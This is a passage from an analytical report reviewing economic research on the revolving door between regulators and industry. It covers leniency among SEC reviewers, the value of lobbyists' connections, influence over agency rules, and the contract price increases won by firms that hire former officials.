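Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a model to estimate the effects of different restrictions. Extending the ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13%. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid a longer ban the same way as a shorter one, by keeping their pay down. In the March draft, the estimated reduction in leniency from a two-year ban was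 2.7%, so the estimate is far from stable. The model also assumes that leniency improves an official's prospects in the private sector, so it can't be used as evidence that it does.

### Loyalty to a former employer

Regulators may also go easy on firms because of jobs they used to have. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva studied the SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Most of these accountants used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most public companies. An SEC accountant who came from Deloitte may therefore have to review financial statements that Deloitte has approved.

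Kubic and colleagues collected the work histories of more than 250 of these accountants and the results of over 19,000 reviews. They compared review teams that included a former employee of the company's audit firm with teams that did not. To see what the teams missed, they looked at financial statements that companies later had to correct. Because a correction shows that there was an error to find, this method avoids much of the difficulty of detecting leniency. The comparison still omits errors that nobody discovered.

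Teams with a connection to the auditor were about 30% less likely to catch the error. In *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, the McCombs School of Business reports a larger gap for the later, published version of the study. Connected teams flagged errors 16–19% of the time, depending on team size, compared with 32% for other teams. That would make connected teams 40–50% less likely to flag an error.

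Connected reviewers also made fewer comments about accounting and pushed back less when companies replied. They were less likely to ask about the parts of the accounts that later turned out to be wrong, and when they did, their questions were less likely to lead the company to correct the errors.

The SEC seems to account for the risk only briefly. In their first year, reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company audited by their old firm, and in their second year the chance rose to 25%. According to the McCombs School of Business, the effect is strongest in the first three to five years and then begins to fade. Kubic and colleagues found a weaker effect among reviewers who had worked elsewhere between the audit firm and the SEC.

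Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, attributes the effect's fading to old professional identities giving way to new ones, and stresses that the effect occurs even when reviewers have no financial stake. Reviewers may feel loyal to their old firm, or a reviewer trained at Deloitte may find Deloitte's methods normal and so fail to question them. Some reviewers may also hope to return to their old firm, but neither of the first two mechanisms requires that, and a ban on later jobs would not address them. The effect may be specific to this kind of work, since deHaan and colleagues found nothing comparable among SEC trial lawyers who had come from private practice.

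The German accounting regulator had a more direct conflict of interest, because it allowed senior officials to sit on the boards of public companies while in office. Heese (2022), in *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?*, found that companies were less likely to face enforcement after appointing one of these officials.

### The clash with the evidence on senior officials

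These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Duchin and Wang, who found that senior regulators with revolving-door careers regulate more and enforce more strictly. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) report the same pattern in *Navigating the Revolving Door*. Joseph Kalmenovitz co-authored both that paper, which associates the revolving door with more rules, and another that associates it with fewer.

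The two papers cover different officials. Duchin and colleagues study the careers of senior regulators, including jobs they held long before. Bunching picks up officials who are thinking about their next job, but it misses many of the most senior ones, because those on the federal executive pay scale face the one-year restriction whatever they earn and can't avoid it by keeping their salaries down.

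The papers also make different comparisons, so both could be right. Suppose that at an agency where many staff want outside jobs, a head with an industry background issues six rules a year and a head without one issues four. At an agency where few do, the figures are twelve and ten. The first agency issues fewer rules, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues found, but at both agencies the heads from industry issue more, as Duchin and colleagues found.

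A similar explanation may apply to enforcement at the SEC. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed cases the agency had already brought, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement activity lawyers undertook. Lawyers who want an outside job could bring fewer cases but fight harder in those they do bring. Testing this would require following the same lawyers from the decision to investigate through to the result in court, which nobody has yet done.

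## Whether firms pay former officials for knowledge or for contacts

The hope of a job can make officials tougher or more lenient, depending largely on what employers want. The human capital hypothesis holds that employers want skill, so an official gains by enforcing the rules well. If employers instead want access, as the connections hypothesis holds, an official gains by pleasing people and may lose friends by fighting a case hard.

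Employers can want both knowledge and contacts. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, cite Elisabeth Kempf's study of 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's, some of whom later joined investment banks. On average, banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. These analysts were not government officials, but a similar pattern could explain why SEC lawyers seem to gain from toughness while patent examiners favour the firms they later join.

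Paying for knowledge can also do harm. Brezis and Cariolle, in *The revolving door, state connections, and inequality of influence*, describe officials who build up "bureaucratic capital", a mixture of contacts and inside knowledge of needlessly complex rules. In their model, the amount that suits an official best is

H = T(τq)^(1/γ).

Here *T* is the number of years in office, τ is the number of years the official will later work in the industry, *q* is the price firms pay for each unit of this capital, and γ reflects how hard institutions make creating the capital. A unit can be either a personal connection or a piece of red tape, so a higher price encourages officials to produce more of both. This is similar to Zheng's account of officials who create demand for their own expertise.

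### Lobbyists and the politicians they know

A former Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist knows how laws are made and has a connection to a senator. It is normally hard to tell whether clients are paying for the knowledge or the connection. But when the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact in the Senate but still knows just as much about tax law or Senate procedure. A sudden fall in the lobbyist's revenue at that point should therefore reflect the value of the contact.

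Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The fall was immediate and long-lasting. In a 2010 column, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had estimated the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year.

The working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reports that lobbyists' revenue had not been falling before their senator left, and that it also dropped for those connected to a small group of senators who left unexpectedly. These findings make it less likely that a change in the political mood caused the drop by hurting both the senator and the lobbyist's clients. In an earlier version of *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, the drop was larger for lobbyists connected to senators with more seniority or more powerful committee posts.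 Lobbyists connected to House members lost revenue only if the member had been senior or had sat on an important committee. One would expect these patterns if clients were paying for access to powerful people.

The 24% excludes the value of the lobbyist's other contacts in Congress. Dwidar and Thomas's *The Limits of the Revolving Door* cites research by McCrain suggesting that much of a former staffer's value comes from relationships with old coworkers. But the lobbyist also loses the use of some knowledge, such as how that senator thinks. The revenue figures show what clients were willing to pay for access, which may be more than it was worth to them.

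Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that when politicians moved to committees dealing with different subjects, lobbyists connected to them became more likely to work on those subjects. They used the lobbying records of about 37,000 people from 1999 to 2008, and counted lobbyists as connected to politicians whose campaigns they had given money to. A health care lobbyist, for example, became more likely to work on defence after a connected politician moved to a committee dealing with defence. If clients wanted only expertise, the lobbyist should have stuck to health care.

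There is also some evidence that expertise matters. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but specialists were more likely than other lobbyists to have connections across party lines, which makes sense if politicians turn to specialists for information.

Specialists and well-connected lobbyists both earned more than others, but the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when that party was in power. Specialists did not earn more when Congress was especially busy with their subject, apparently because non-specialists took the extra work. Bertrand and colleagues' published conclusion is more cautious than their 2011 working paper, in which they called the premium for connections "considerably larger".

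Bertrand and colleagues' measure of expertise may miss some experts. The measure counts lobbyists as experts if they work on a narrow range of issues, but someone who follows politicians to new committees will end up working on many. A lobbyist with good contacts and deep knowledge of several subjects would therefore look well connected but not expert. Bertrand and colleagues also suggest that some connected lobbyists are valuable because they understand a politician's voters or because the politician trusts what they say. In such cases it makes little sense to ask whether the client is paying for the contact or the information.

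Both studies are mainly about Congress, and many of the lobbyists in the second had never worked in government. Contacts may be less useful with regulators, because an agency has its own experts, has to respond to significant public comments on its rules and may have to defend those rules in court.

In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You argue that congressional staff who want lobbying jobs try to show off their legislative skills. According to Dwidar and Thomas, the study found that these staff produced more legislation on subjects of interest to lobbyists before leaving, and gave lobbying firms more access to the member they worked for. The extra legislation fits the human capital hypothesis, and the greater access fits the connections hypothesis.

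### Influence on agency rules

US agencies usually make a rule by publishing a draft, inviting comments and then issuing a final version. Researchers can use these documents to test whether organisations that employ former officials have more influence.

Ban and You (2017) studied rulemaking under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Brezis and Cariolle report that Ban and You found regulators were more likely to cite a financial firm's comments in a final rule if the firm had hired former SEC staff. Comparisons between firms must account for size, because large banks can afford both detailed comments and former officials. Brezis and Cariolle found that, among the 20 biggest diversified US banks, the top fifth by revenue accounted for about 80% of revolving-door moves.

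Dwidar and Thomas studied 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups submitted to 86 agencies between 2000 and 2016. They used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases of at least six words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule, then counted the comment's words in those phrases. They adjusted for the comment's length and for wording it shared with the draft rule, since a comment that quotes the draft will often match the final rule too.

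Groups that employed a larger share of former federal officials as lobbyists did no better on this measure. Groups with more lobbyists from federal agencies also did no better, even though those lobbyists should have had the most relevant knowledge and contacts. Dwidar and Thomas had expected both kinds of lobbyists to help, and they describe the results as "genuinely surprising".

Ban and You's result is compatible with theirs because being cited is different from succeeding. Suppose a bank asks the SEC to exempt small trades from a rule. The SEC might discuss the request and reject it, which gives the bank a citation but no exemption. It might also grant the exemption in its own words, in which case the software may find no match. Citations show that an agency paid attention to a comment, and matching text shows that it may have copied some of the wording, but neither directly shows whether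 the organisation got what it wanted.

The studies also measure connections differently. Ban and You looked at firms that had hired people from the SEC. Dwidar and Thomas counted experience at any federal agency, so a group's lobbyist who was once an environmental official would count as connected even when the group was commenting on a banking rule. This broader measure makes it harder to detect the value of a contact at a particular agency.

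Dwidar and Thomas overstate their finding when they conclude that hiring former agency employees "has no bearing" on success. Only 49 of the 749 lobbyists in their sample had worked for a federal agency, and the main analysis used 610 observations, far fewer than the number of comments. The study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also leaves out rules that agencies withdrew. Getting a rule withdrawn may be a lobbyist's greatest success, although agencies withdrew fewer than 2% of the proposed rules in the data.

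Former officials may also have their greatest influence before an agency publishes a draft rule. Dwidar and Thomas point out that agencies consult selected outsiders off the record at this stage, and that they are more likely to invite business and professional groups, which employ most of the former officials in the study's sample. A group that has already shaped the draft has less need to change it through a public comment.

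Some evidence on enforcement suggests that contacts help at agencies, since deHaan and colleagues found that the SEC got weaker results against law firms with many of its former lawyers. But those lawyers also knew how the SEC prepares its cases, so their clients may have benefited from that knowledge as well.

### Former regulators in company management

Counting hires cannot show whether firms pay former officials for their knowledge or their contacts. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials who had joined AI companies, but did not measure whether they influenced policy.

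Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired people who had worked at the Federal Reserve, the SEC or four other regulators. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. The average rise was 0.8% when the person was hired as a board member or one of the top three executives. Changes among the top three executives that didn't involve a former regulator brought no average gain.

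For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.6% rise is $60 million, so investors evidently expected something valuable. But a share price reflects expected profits from any source. Investors would pay more for a firm if they expected it to manage its risks better or its regulator to treat it more gently. They might also see the hire as a sign that the firm was close to resolving a dispute with the regulator.

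The changes in risk are more informative. In the quarter after the hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Shive and Forster found that the firms also reduced their leverage (their reliance on borrowed money), partly by paying lower dividends, which suggests that the fall in volatility did not come only from investors expecting fewer fines. Firms that employed former regulators also more often had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. A firm that had bought protection from its regulator would seem to have little reason to do these things, so the results fit the regulatory schooling hypothesis better.

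However, the former regulators may not have caused the fall in risk. Firms did not become safer when their chief executive gained regulatory experience by being elected to the board of a regional Federal Reserve bank. Shive and Forster conclude that firms hire former regulators when they already see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because the regulator has asked them to.

Shive and Forster also found little evidence that regulators brought fewer enforcement actions or imposed lower fines in the two years before or after a firm hired a former official. Leniency before the hire would have suggested a quid pro quo, and leniency afterwards would have suggested that the official's contacts were helping. But the data cover only public enforcement, so they would miss investigations that regulators quietly dropped. Shive and Forster conclude only that any quid pro quo is not flagrant.

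Emery and Faccio covered far more of the economy, searching the work histories of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018 for experience at 187 federal agencies. They found that firms hire more former officials after an agency tightens the rules on their industry. This fits the regulatory schooling hypothesis, but contacts also become more valuable when rules are strict.

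Emery and Faccio's main test looks at government contracts rather than fines. If a firm hires an official as a reward for past favours, it should win more contracts from that official's agency before the hire, whereas if the official brings something useful to the firm, the extra contracts should come afterwards. They call the second possibility the "knowledge" hypothesis, but they include personal connections in it. Their conclusion that the evidence favours "knowledge" therefore leaves open whether firms are paying for knowledge or for contacts.

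On average, a firm had a 2.75% chance of winning a contract from a given agency in a given year. After the firm hired someone who had left the agency within the past two years, the chance was 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points higher. Hiring people who had left earlier, typically about 14 years before, brought no such increase. This suggests that firms benefit from something that goes out of date, such as contacts or an understanding of current procedures, and not just from hiring able people.

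Emery and Faccio's evidence against a quid pro quo is weaker than their conclusion suggests. A firm's chance of winning a contract was already 2.1 percentage points higher in the year before it hired a former official, almost the same increase as afterwards. They suggest that firms may hire officials to help carry out contracts they have just won. The increase before the hire was also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when they compared these firms with similar ones that had not hired a former official.

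They then looked at presidential appointees who joined firms in the year after an election, reasoning that these people had the power and the motive to do favours before leaving office. They found no significant increase in the firms' contracts before the appointees joined. But the key estimate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the test could not reliably detect an increase of two points.

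Whatever former officials bring to a firm, the government may pay for it. Emery and Faccio also examined how often firms negotiated a higher price after signing a contract:

| | No recent former official at the firm | Recent former official at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the price rises | 0.86% | 2.10% |
| Average rise, when there is one | 188% of the original price | 238% of the original price |
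| Expected extra cost per contract | 1.62% of the original price | 5.00% of the original price |

The difference in expected cost is 3.38% of the original price. Emery and Faccio apply this percentage to the $813 billion of contracts that firms signed while they had a recent former official in a top position, and estimate that the revolving door cost the government an extra $27.5 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because they apply the average percentage for all contracts to a total that comes disproportionately from large ones. In their own results, large contracts had much smaller percentage increases.

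The increases were concentrated in fixed-price contracts, which agencies generally use for simpler work. This counts against the innocent explanation that firms hire former officials to manage difficult projects whose costs are likely to rise. In an article for ProMarket, Emery and Faccio suggest that some firms bid low to win a contract, planning to raise the price later. A former official could help by knowing the agency's procedures or the people who approve the changes.

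If these firms want procedural knowledge, they are paying for a skill, but one that would not make an official stricter. An official could learn procedure as easily by approving price increases as by refusing them.
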